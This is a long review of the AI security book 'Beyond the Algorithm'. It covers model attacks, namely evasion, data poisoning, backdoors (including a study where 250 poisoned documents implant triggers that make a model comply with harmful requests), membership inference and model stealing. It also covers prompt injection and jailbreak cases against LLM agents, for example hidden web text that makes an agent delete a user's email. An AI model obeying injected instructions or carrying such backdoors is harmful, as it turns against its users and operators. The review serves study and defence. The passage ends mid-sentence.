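# Beyond the Algorithm: AI, Security, Privacy, and Ethics, by Omar Santos and Petar Radanliev

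## The book, its authors, its readers and its reception

*Beyond the Algorithm*, by Omar Santos and Petar Radanliev, is an introduction to the security, privacy, ethics and law of artificial intelligence (AI). Addison-Wesley, an imprint of the education publisher Pearson, published the 336-page first edition on 30 January 2024. Santos is a security engineer at the network equipment company Cisco, and Radanliev is a computer science researcher at the University of Oxford. In the preface they promise an easy overview that draws on cybersecurity, law, philosophy and data science. Two of their tables on law have 2023 in their titles, and one web reference was retrieved in October 2023, so the book describes AI as it was about three years ago.

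The eight chapters divide the subject as follows. The page counts come from the publisher's table of contents.

| Chapter | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | History of AI and machine learning |
| 2 | 32 | Main techniques, hardware and types of AI |
| 3 | 40 | Generative AI and large language models |
| 4 | 38 | Attacks on models, and a ranked list of risks from the security nonprofit OWASP |
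| 5 | 24 | Attackers' methods, in the order of a catalogue kept by the US nonprofit MITRE |
| 6 | 32 | Security of the systems and infrastructure around a model |
| 7 | 42 | Privacy and ethics |
| 8 | 28 | Law and regulation |

The first three chapters are background and take up 104 of the book's 268 pages. Security takes up 94 pages, and privacy and ethics together take up 70. A reader who already knows what a neural network is can skip the background chapters, which are more than a third of the book.

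Without buying the book, anyone can read its preface, Chapter 5, and a companion file that Pearson issued with the audiobook. The file has the figures, tables, code, exercises, and answers for all eight chapters, but little of the prose.

### The authors

Santos works mostly on finding, reporting and fixing software flaws. He leads the Red Team Village at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference; a red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. He also chairs the committee behind the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format for security warnings, and he later took a role in the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. His background shows in the choice of examples. The longest in Chapter 6, at three pages in the companion file, is a complete CSAF document about a flaw in an invented product.

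According to the author notes, Radanliev spent ten years as a cybersecurity manager at the bank RBS and five as a lead penetration tester for the Ministry of Defence before going into research. His subjects at Oxford include AI, quantum computing and blockchain, which probably explains why a book on AI law closes its last chapter with a short story about quantum computers and cyberattacks in Oxford in 2050. The technical editors, whose job was to check the content, were Uchenna Daniel Ani and Carsten Maple.

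### Models, training data, language models and agents

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples, called its *training data*, and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Training searches for values of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, that make its errors on the examples small. If *f* is the model, θ its parameters, and each example pairs an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, training looks for the θ that minimises the average of *L*(*f*θ(*x*), *y*), where *L* measures how wrong an answer is. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam.

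Santos and Radanliev define training data as a "collection of labeled samples". That fits the spam filter but is too narrow, because their next table describes unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. The omission matters for the rest of the book because the systems they discuss at greatest length learn chiefly from unlabelled text.

Those systems are *language models*. A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

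P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In training, the correct next token is the one that appears in the text, so no separate answers are needed. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The developers of ChatGPT and its competitors start with this procedure, then train the models further to follow instructions.

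The answers to the Chapter 3 questions correctly give the training objective and the reason for using transformers, the network design behind current language models. Two other answers are wrong and could mislead a beginner.

Santos and Radanliev write that a transformer's encoder, which reads the input, turns it into a "fixed-length vector representation", a list of numbers whose size never changes. This describes an older design for machine translation. A transformer's encoder produces a separate vector for each token, so a longer input produces more vectors, and the part that generates the output can use any of them. The GPT models have no separate encoder.

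The book also defines prompt engineering as a way of "fine-tuning" a model with well-designed prompts. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's parameters, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged. The difference matters in a book about security because someone who can only type prompts can affect the answers in one conversation, while someone who can tamper with the training data can change the answers every user gets.

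An *AI agent* is a language model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. The software around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it stops or reaches a limit. In January 2024 agents were still mostly experimental, and Santos and Radanliev have one short section on them, about a program called Auto-GPT. The section begins on page 97 and the chapter summary on page 98.

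### Security and misalignment

Security means protecting a system from an adversary, a person or group who wants it to fail or to work for them. In *misalignment*, which can occur without an adversary, a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend.

An agent that manages someone's email can cause harm with or without an attacker. In a security failure, a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them and forwards private files. The agent could also delete two years of correspondence because its owner asked for a tidy inbox and it treated "tidy" as "empty". The owner may be no better off in the second case than in the first, but the remedies only partly overlap. Filtering out malicious messages helps only in the first case, while requiring approval before the agent forwards or deletes anything would help in both. A security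 team that looks only for intruders has no reason to suspect the agent itself.

A third kind of failure, the ordinary mistake, is easy to confuse with the other two. The Chapter 6 warning concerns an invented image recogniser called SentinelAI, which occasionally mistakes harmless household objects for dangerous tools. The product is inaccurate, but no one is attacking it and it is not pursuing a goal. Santos and Radanliev nevertheless write this up as a security vulnerability, with an identification number and a planned fix. There is a reasonable case for this, since people who rely on the product need to know about the fault whatever its cause, but it blurs the line between mistakes and the other kinds of failure. A Chapter 1 diagram of cyber risks "from the Use of AI by Adversaries" also blurs it by placing biased results and a lack of explainability next to data poisoning.

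The table of contents has no heading for misalignment, but two related topics are covered. The first is excessive agency, an item on the OWASP list about giving a model more power than its task needs. The second is artificial super intelligence, a hypothetical AI better than people at everything, which Santos and Radanliev describe in Chapter 2 but set aside because nobody has built it. This was a normal choice of scope for an introduction to security written in 2023, when most books on the subject were about attackers.

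### Who it is for

Descriptions of the book's intended readers conflict. Santos and Radanliev write in the preface that the text is technical enough for academic researchers, and that policymakers, lawyers and security professionals will also find it easy to follow. They say graduate students in computer science and cybersecurity are likely to gain most. O'Reilly, which runs an online library of technical books, labels the book "Beginner to intermediate". getAbstract tags its 15-minute summary for business readers "For Beginners" and recommends the book as a "non-technical overview".

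The exercises suggest that the beginner labels are more accurate. In one Chapter 1 exercise, readers are given two paragraphs about AI and then answer questions such as what its two categories are; the answer, narrow and general, is in the first paragraph. A graduate student in computer science would learn nothing from it. But "non-technical" is wrong too. The companion file has eight examples in Python: three generative models, a program that classifies the mood of a sentence, three attacks on models, and a demonstration of a privacy technique. Not all of them run as printed, and a lawyer who can't program could not follow most of them. The book seems to be written for two kinds of reader, with easier material at the beginning and end and harder material in the middle.

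Someone studying alone will also have trouble with the answers. In one Chapter 2 exercise, the reader must choose between supervised learning, unsupervised learning and deep learning for each of five business problems. The printed answer to the fourth is "Association Rule Learning", which was not one of the choices. It is usually a kind of unsupervised learning, so a reader who picked that would be right but might think they were wrong. The first problem is about predicting "customer mix", but its answer is about customer churn (which customers will leave). Symbolic AI, the older approach based on logic and explicit rules, declines in the 1980s in the preface but in the 1970s in the Chapter 1 exercise. For the practical exercises in Chapters 3 and 5, the answer section has one stock sentence instead of a solution.

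### The reading lists

Three chapters end with lists of further reading. The Chapter 3 list misdates "Deep Learning", a well-known survey in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, to 2006. The Chapter 6 list gives the same volume and page numbers but the correct year, 2015. The error matters because most of the results in the survey came after 2006.

Another entry lists "Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference" as a 2019 IEEE journal article by George Papamakarios, Theo Pavlakou and Iain Murray. Papamakarios wrote that paper with four different co-authors, and it was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021.

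The last entry on the list, "TGPT-4: Iterative Alignment and Scalable Language Models", is the most doubtful. The list credits it to "T. B. Brown et al." and dates it 2022. Tom Brown is the first named author on OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described it in the "GPT-4 Technical Report". The entry matches neither document, so a reader would need to find the paper before citing it.

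In the preface, Santos and Radanliev tell readers to register their copy with the publisher for updates and corrections. The book's public page has no list of errata. The page footers in the companion file are dated 30 April 2024, three months after publication, and that version contains all of the slips above.

### Reception

There is very little evidence of how the book was received, and no academic journal appears to have reviewed it. The most visible professional assessment is from getAbstract, a company that selects and summarises books for busy managers. It rates the book 8 out of 10 and calls it applicable and well structured, but this is not evidence that an expert checked the technical content. The summary places Alan Turing at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, although he died in 1954. This mistake may well be getAbstract's own, since nothing in the freely available parts of the book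 puts him there.

The book has few reader ratings or reviews. One book-listing site shows an average of 4.5 stars from four ratings but doesn't indicate where they came from. Four ratings are too few to show much about the book's reception, even if none came from the authors' friends. The audiobook's Audible page has a review from one listener, who thought the content valuable but the recording "simply painful", because the narrator keeps referring listeners to a PDF of several hundred pages. The complaint is fair, since much of the book's content is in tables and code, which don't work as audio.

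The most favorable description of the book is in the University of Oxford's *Pearson publishes AI security book 'Beyond the Algorithm'*. Radanliev's own department issued this notice before the book was published, and it should be treated as an announcement. Oxford students and staff can read the electronic version free through the university's subscriptions, but the notice doesn't mention any course that assigns the book.

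### A later book on the same subject

*Practical AI Security* (Farlow, 2026), published two and a half years after Santos and Radanliev's book, covers many of the same topics, including data poisoning, model theft, prompt injection, and the OWASP and MITRE lists. Harriet Farlow runs an Australian AI security company and has a doctorate in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool models. Her 392-page book, from No Starch Press, has more than 30 Python demonstrations that readers can run, while Santos and Radanliev's companion file has eight examples, some of them broken.

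The larger difference between the books is their scope. Farlow teaches readers to work out how someone might attack an agent and to test models for "safety failures, bias, and alignment risks", and she includes a separate chapter on AI safety. Santos and Radanliev write more about privacy, ethics and law, with two full chapters where Farlow has one on governance. A security engineer choosing between them in late 2026 should probably take Farlow's book, which is newer, has far more practice material and comes with a public errata page. Santos and Radanliev's book better suits someone who wants the technical and legal sides in one volume and is willing to check the details elsewhere.

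## Attacks on machine-learning models

Chapter 4 of *Beyond the Algorithm* is mostly about attacks on models. Researchers developed many of these attacks on image classifiers and other small models, before language models became common products. The attacks differ in the part of the system the attacker acts on and in the attacker's goal.

| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the attacker wants |
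|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to a finished model | A wrong answer to that input |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | The training data | A model that is worse at everything |
| Targeted data poisoning | The training data | Wrong answers to a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | The training data or the model file | A chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger |
| Membership inference | Usually only the model's answers | To know whether a given record was in the training data |
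| Model inversion | The model's answers, sometimes its parameters | To reconstruct what the training data looked like |
| Model stealing | Only the model's answers | A copy of the model |

The short definitions in the book's answer section mostly agree with this table, but the one for model inversion is too loose. Santos and Radanliev write that the training data "can be inferred", which is also true of membership inference.

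*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification issued by the US standards agency NIST, groups the attacks by the damage they do. Indiscriminate poisoning harms availability, because the model stops being useful. Evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoors harm integrity. The remaining three count as breaches of privacy, which is slightly odd for model stealing, since the secret belongs to a company rather than a person. The grouping helps defenders set priorities. A hospital selling access to a model trained on patient records should worry about privacy first, while the owner of a spam filter should worry about evasion.

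### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made models classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

The book demonstrates evasion with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Ordinary training asks how the error *L* would change if the parameters changed, and adjusts them to reduce it. The attack leaves the parameters alone and asks how *L* would change if each pixel changed. It then moves every pixel in the direction that increases the error:

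x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, a list with one number per pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, ε (epsilon). Clipping keeps the result a valid image. For example, with ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 might move to 1.05, and clipping would bring it back to 1.

Small changes can do so much damage because there are many of them. For small ε, and ignoring clipping, the new error is approximately

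L(x′) ≈ L(x) + ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Suppose the average size of the gradient is 0.01 per pixel. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the error rises by about 0.78, which more than halves the probability the model gives to the right digit, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range.

The companion file prints no results for the book's seven values of ε. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, used the same seven and got these accuracies on 10,000 test images:

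| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.12% | 96.05% | 87.43% | 71.08% | 48.59% | 27.18% | 14.11% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The current version of the tutorial attacks a larger network than the book's, so these numbers only approximate what a reader of the book would see. The book and the tutorial use the same attack function, including its comments. The tutorial is not among the three works on the chapter's reading list, though the chapter's text may credit it.

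Larger changes to an image fool the model more often but are easier to see. Inkawhich notes that the changes start to show at 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, although a person can still read the digits. At 0.1, the model still gets seven out of eight digits right. Photographs can be much easier to attack. In the best-known example, a change of 0.007 makes a model label a panda as a gibbon.

The method requires the model's parameters to compute the gradient. An attacker who can only send queries can, for example, build a copy by model stealing, compute the gradient on the copy, and try the resulting images on the original. This often works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool similar ones.

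### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning happens during training. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker mislabels thousands of emails at random, which makes a spam filter worse for everyone. In targeted poisoning, the attacker might mark one sender's emails as legitimate and leave the rest of the filter working. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds spam that contains an odd phrase and marks it as legitimate. After training, the filter lets through any email with that phrase.

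Santos and Radanliev accurately diagram a backdoor attack in four steps: poison the data, train the model, deploy it, and use the trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the deployed model behaves normally on nearly all inputs, and a developer can't easily test for a trigger without knowing what it is.

According to the diagram, the attacker needs "a small amount of manipulated data". For language models, researchers used to express that amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share is the wrong measure. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger models.

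Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy per token and is higher when text is harder to predict. Text was visibly broken when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

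For the largest model, those 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. To reach 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Few people could get that much text into a training set unnoticed, but one person could create 250 web pages.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They found it again in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The fine-tuning attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

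The study is good evidence that backdoors can get into a model, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive into a finished product, after realistic training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Making a model write gibberish is also a simple goal, and getting an agent to do something harmful in a particular situation might take more poisoned documents. The developer has one advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before training, and the developer can search the data and test the model afterwards.

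### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. If a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

The book's code for this attack uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It trains a target model on 40,000 of them and a shadow model, a stand-in that the attacker controls, on another 10,000. It then trains an attack model on the shadow model's outputs and prints the attack model's accuracy. The outline resembles the standard method, but the code can't measure membership in the training data.

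The program would stop with an error before it got that far. The attack model is another copy of the image network, which takes images with three colour channels, but the code gives it ten class scores.

A reader could fix this by substituting a network that accepts ten numbers, but the labels would still be wrong. The code trains the attack model on the photographs' classes instead of the labels "member" and "not a member", so it learns to turn the shadow model's scores for a cat into the label "cat", which the shadow model could already do.

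The final test has the same problem, and it also uses the wrong photographs. They all come from the 10,000 test images, which the target model never saw in training. The correct answer is therefore always "not a member", and a program that gave this answer every time would be 100% accurate without detecting anything. If the repaired code printed an accuracy of 60%, that would only mean it had put 60% of the photographs in the right class.

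A working method has existed since Shokri and colleagues' *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). It relies on the fact that training reduces a model's errors on its training examples, so the model tends to be more confident about records it has seen. The attacker doesn't know which records the target saw, and learns what the difference looks like from models where the answer is known:

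1. Train several shadow models on data similar to the target's.
2. Query each shadow model with its own training records and label the outputs "in". Query it with an equal number of other records and label those outputs "out".
3. Train a classifier to tell "in" from "out".
4. Query the target with the record in question and give its output to the classifier.

The book uses a single shadow model, which is enough for the attack in *ML-Leaks* (2018) as well. The book's data would also be enough for a working version of the attack. Half of the shadow model's training images could serve as "in" examples and half of the test images as "out" examples. A fair final test would combine the 5,000 unused test images with 5,000 of the target's training images, so that guessing would score 50%.

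An easier attack would have suited a beginner's book better. It classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's confidence in the correct answer is above some threshold, so it needs only a few lines of code and no attack model. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), a similarly simple threshold test came close to the accuracy of the shadow-model attack.

Large language models are harder targets because they see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have less chance to become unusually confident about any one passage. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that the attacks it tested barely beat guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) reported better results with an attack that needs more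 computation because it trains many reference models, but in practical settings the probability that it ranked a random member above a random non-member stayed below 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is probably too weak to prove that a company trained on a particular article. A model fine-tuned for many rounds on a small set of medical records should be much more exposed.

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a training record they don't already have. With a face recogniser, the attacker can start from a blank image and adjust it until the model identifies it with high confidence as a particular employee. To make these adjustments, the attacker can use the same gradient as in the evasion attack but follow it in the direction that lowers the error. The result usually looks like a typical member of the class rather than any one training image, so inversion reveals the most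 when a class contains only one person.

### Model stealing

Santos and Radanliev define model stealing well, as using a model's outputs to build another that performs similarly. But their example gives the attacker too much help. The target is a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. The attacker uses it to classify 120 flowers, then trains a small neural network on the results.

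Those 120 flowers are the target's own training data. A random forest reproduces nearly all the labels it was trained on, so the copy trains on almost the original dataset. A real attacker would have to find or invent other inputs. The code also compares the copy's predictions with the true species, but it should measure how often the copy agrees with the target, including when the target is wrong.

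Copying a model through queries has since become a commercial dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is a normal way for laboratories to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. The figures come from a competitor of the accused, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes them to Anthropic.

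### The book's table of defences

A table near the end of Chapter 4 pairs six kinds of attack with 23 defensive measures, with no indication of how well each defense works. Some are sound, but two of the four listed against evasion had failed years before the book came out.

Defensive distillation is a defence that trains a second network on the first one's probabilities in a way that makes the second extremely confident. Its gradient becomes so close to zero that the fast gradient sign method can't use it to find changes to the input that fool the network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner instead used the scores the network computes before it turns them into probabilities, and their attacks succeeded every time. Distillation had made the gradient hard to use, but the network was as easy to fool as before.

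Feature squeezing is a defense against images altered to fool a model. It simplifies an image, for example by blurring it or using fewer shades, and flags the image if the model's answer changes a lot. Warren He and colleagues defeated it in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) by searching for images that fool the model both before and after simplification.

Adversarial training deserves its place in the table. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly:

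minimise over θ the average of max L(fθ(x + δ), y), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

This makes training slower, often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and gives little assurance against larger changes or other kinds of change, such as rotation. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that models trained this way can also be more vulnerable to membership inference attacks. Certified defences, the remaining entry, give a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes up to a stated size.

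Data sanitisation and anomaly detection are sensible defences against poisoning, but they are difficult because a filter would have to find 250 documents among hundreds of millions. Federated learning is a doubtful choice because the server never sees the training data and so can't clean it. Many participants train a shared model on their own data and send the server only their changes to its parameters, which the server averages. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) showed that one malicious participant could enlarge its changes enough to survive the averaging and plant a working backdoor in a single round. Secure multiparty computation, also in this row, lets several parties compute something together without revealing their data, which protects privacy but may also help to hide poisoning.

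The table lists regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, as a defence against membership inference. This should help, but it is not a complete defence, because Shokri and colleagues found only an imperfect relationship between overfitting and the success of their attack. The strongest defence in this row is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. The advice on model inversion seems inconsistent, because it recommends regularisation but also "complex model structures", which can make memorising easier.

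Rate limiting, the first defense listed against model stealing, restricts how many queries a customer can send. This makes copying harder, but the campaigns that Anthropic described averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. A limit low enough to stop them could also block many paying customers, so a provider has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

The table lists looking for anomalies in the model's predictions as a defense against backdoors, but this can't reveal much until someone uses the trigger. The table omits further training on clean data, which weakened the German backdoor.

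## Attacks on applications and agents built on language models

An attacker without direct access to a model or its training data may still misuse it. When companies connect language models to email, databases and payment systems, the weak point is often the system around the model. Santos and Radanliev present this second idea of AI security through the OWASP list in Chapter 4, the MITRE catalogue in Chapter 5, and the inventories and warnings in Chapter 6.

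### Trust boundaries and prompt injection

A trust boundary is a place in a system where information passes from something the owner doesn't control to something the owner relies on. Programmers should check everything that crosses it. The book's diagram marks two trust boundaries in a system with six parts: a person, an application, a language model, outside sources of prompts, internal data, and functions that run on the company's servers.

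The diagram is useful because it shows that the model receives more than the user's question. The developer's instructions, the question, and a web page that the user wants summarised all arrive as tokens in one sequence. The model computes the next token from all of them, and nothing in that calculation separates instructions from quoted text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into this sequence to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's.

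Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. A developer can label each piece of text with its origin, as the book recommends, but the labels are tokens too. Training makes a model likely to treat text according to its label but doesn't guarantee that it will.

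In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. In Chapter 5's example, someone tells a chatbot to discard its earlier commands and then uses it to get into private databases. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the instructions where the model will read them. In one of the book's examples, a hidden prompt on a web page makes a model delete the emails of a user who only wanted a summary. In another, a hidden prompt in a CV makes a recruiter's model recommend the applicant. Indirect injection is harder to police because the attacker doesn't need an account with the application.

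The only attack prompt the book prints in full is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. It asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story about Machiavelli. The caption, "Prompt Injection Example", is defensible because OWASP counts jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. But the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an indirect injection. Better refusals wouldn't solve prompt injection, because an injected request such as "forward this email" can be harmless in itself and a problem only because it comes from the wrong person. A reader who learned only from the book's example might think better refusals would be enough.

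Santos and Radanliev acknowledge that nothing inside a language model completely prevents prompt injection, and they suggest four ways to reduce the risk:

1. Give the model only the access it needs.
2. Ask the user before it does anything privileged, such as sending or deleting email.
3. Mark outside content as untrusted.
4. Treat the model itself as a potential threat.

This is good advice. The first two measures are the most dependable because they limit the damage when an injection succeeds. But someone who has to approve fifty actions a day will probably stop reading them.

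Attacks of this kind became a practical concern as agents spread. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described how, within ten days in July, four research teams demonstrated four different ways to break AI agents. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from December in which Alibaba Cloud, as part of its measures against abuse, sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. The company says it will stop. The book's account fits this case well, because the prompts came from outside the trust boundary and an agent with no access to sensitive files would have had little to reveal. However, the attackers in the book's examples are thieves, vandals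 and cheats, so a reader might not think to distrust a cloud provider.

### The OWASP lists

The ten risks in Chapter 4 follow the first OWASP Top Ten for LLMs, from 2023. OWASP published a revised list for 2025, which keeps most of the original risks, some under different names. The numbers in the table are ranks.

| In the book | In the 2025 list | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection | Stayed first |
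| 2. Insecure output handling | 5. Improper output handling | Renamed |
| 3. Training data poisoning | 4. Data and model poisoning | Widened to include tampering with models |
| 4. Model denial of service | 10. Unbounded consumption | Widened to include runaway costs |
| 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3. Supply chain | Moved up |
| 6. Sensitive information disclosure | 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Moved up |
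| 7. Insecure plugin design | None | Dropped as a separate risk |
| 8. Excessive agency | 6. Excessive agency | Moved up |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | Now about the false answer as well as the user's trust in it |
| 10. Model theft | 10. Unbounded consumption | Merged |
| None | 7. System prompt leakage | New |
| None | 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | New |

Output handling is what an application does with a model's answer. If the application runs the answer as code without checking it, an attacker can use an injected prompt to attack the server. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and developers sometimes wrongly include passwords in it. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. Applications use them to find documents relevant to a question, so an attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence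 the answers.

In December 2025 OWASP added a separate top ten for applications built on agents. The first entry is goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do, often through prompt injection. The next two, tool misuse and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, cover much of what the book discusses under excessive agency. The book has no real counterpart to several other entries, such as poisoning an agent's memory, insecure messages between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. The last entry is rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose or authorised scope.

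### MITRE ATLAS and the attack on FakeMedAI

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the goals (*tactics*) and methods (*techniques*) of attackers who target AI systems. For instance, stealing a password is a technique that serves the tactic of initial access. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks.

Chapter 5 introduces ATLAS with a story about FakeMedAI, an invented company in North Carolina whose model predicts which patients will fall seriously ill. A Russian hacker group attacks it. The events match the book's twelve tactics roughly as follows:

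| Tactic | What the hackers do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Study the company's website, press releases and staff profiles |
| Resource development | Collect similar public models and data, and write malware |
| Initial access | Trick a junior administrator into opening an infected file |
| Model access | Reach the servers that hold the models |
| Execution | Run the malware |
| Persistence | Hide it where it will survive a restart |
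| Defence evasion | Delete logs and fool the AI security software |
| Discovery | Map the network |
| Collection | Gather patient records and algorithms |
| Attack staging | Give the model a slight bias |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out slowly |
| Impact | Cause false predictions and sell the data |

Most of this is ordinary computer crime, which is a fair lesson for a company that worries about exotic attacks on its models while a junior administrator opens attachments without checking them. It is implausible that the altered model passes "regular integrity checks". Such a check normally compares a fingerprint computed from the file with a stored one, and changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. The hackers would have had to replace the stored fingerprint too, or the company's checks must have been very poor.

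The explanations after the story vary oddly in difficulty. The pages on defence evasion and collection compare hacking to hide-and-seek and a treasure hunt, though the book has just used the term "process hollowing" without defining it. An example about evading a virus scanner uses a picture of a cat that a model mistakes for a dog, which does not explain how someone could evade a scanner.

The story doesn't involve a language model, and the chapter's tables of techniques leave out prompt injection, which has its own page near the end. ATLAS now lists prompt injection as a technique and has added tactics, including privilege escalation and credential access. In October 2025, MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on agents, including planting false information in an agent's memory and using the agent's own tools to send data out. Readers can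 learn the idea of ATLAS from the book, but they will need MITRE's website for the current list.

### Supply chains and AI BOMs

FakeMedAI also installs a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch. This part of the story really happened to people who installed a test version of PyTorch in December 2022. It was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from someone else.

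AI systems have more of these ingredients than ordinary software, because developers also download datasets and trained models. Santos and Radanliev describe an experiment in which the company Mithril Security altered an open language model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. They also warn that opening a model file can run code. Files in pickle, a common Python format, carry this risk because they can contain instructions as well as data. A newer format, safetensors, stores the parameters without any code. This protects the computer that opens the file, but the model could still have a backdoor.

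An AI bill of materials, or AI BOM, is an inventory of the data, models and software in an AI system. When news of a bad component comes out, a company with good inventories can find the affected products in minutes. The book's short history of the idea wrongly credits model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, to a 2022 blog post by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell and other colleagues had proposed them in a paper that first appeared in 2018.

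Santos also wrote a schema, or template, that lets a program check whether an AI BOM has the required fields, but not whether the entries are true. If a supplier doesn't know about 250 poisoned documents in its training data, the AI BOM won't list them.

### A security notice for a wrong answer

The Chapter 6 notice about SentinelAI, the inaccurate image recogniser, is an example of a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document. Suppliers use these documents to tell customers whether a known flaw affects a product, with one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. The book's diagram of the statuses has a bad misprint. The text for "affected" says that the product is *not* affected and then recommends action.

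A vulnerability usually means a weakness that someone can exploit to break a system's security. SentinelAI's ordinary mistakes don't meet this definition, and every image classifier makes some. The digit recogniser in the PyTorch tutorial got 88 of 10,000 images wrong before anyone attacked it. If each wrong answer were a vulnerability, every model would need a permanent notice. The supplier also couldn't honestly change the status to "fixed", because version 1.1 only promises fewer mistakes.

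Security notices are better reserved for errors that an attacker can produce on purpose. One would be appropriate, for example, if a sticker reliably made SentinelAI overlook a knife. For ordinary inaccuracy, customers need to know the error rate and the conditions in which it rises, but the notice doesn't include this information.

The document also departs from CSAF 2.0, the standard it names in its second field. The differences are small but they matter to a program:

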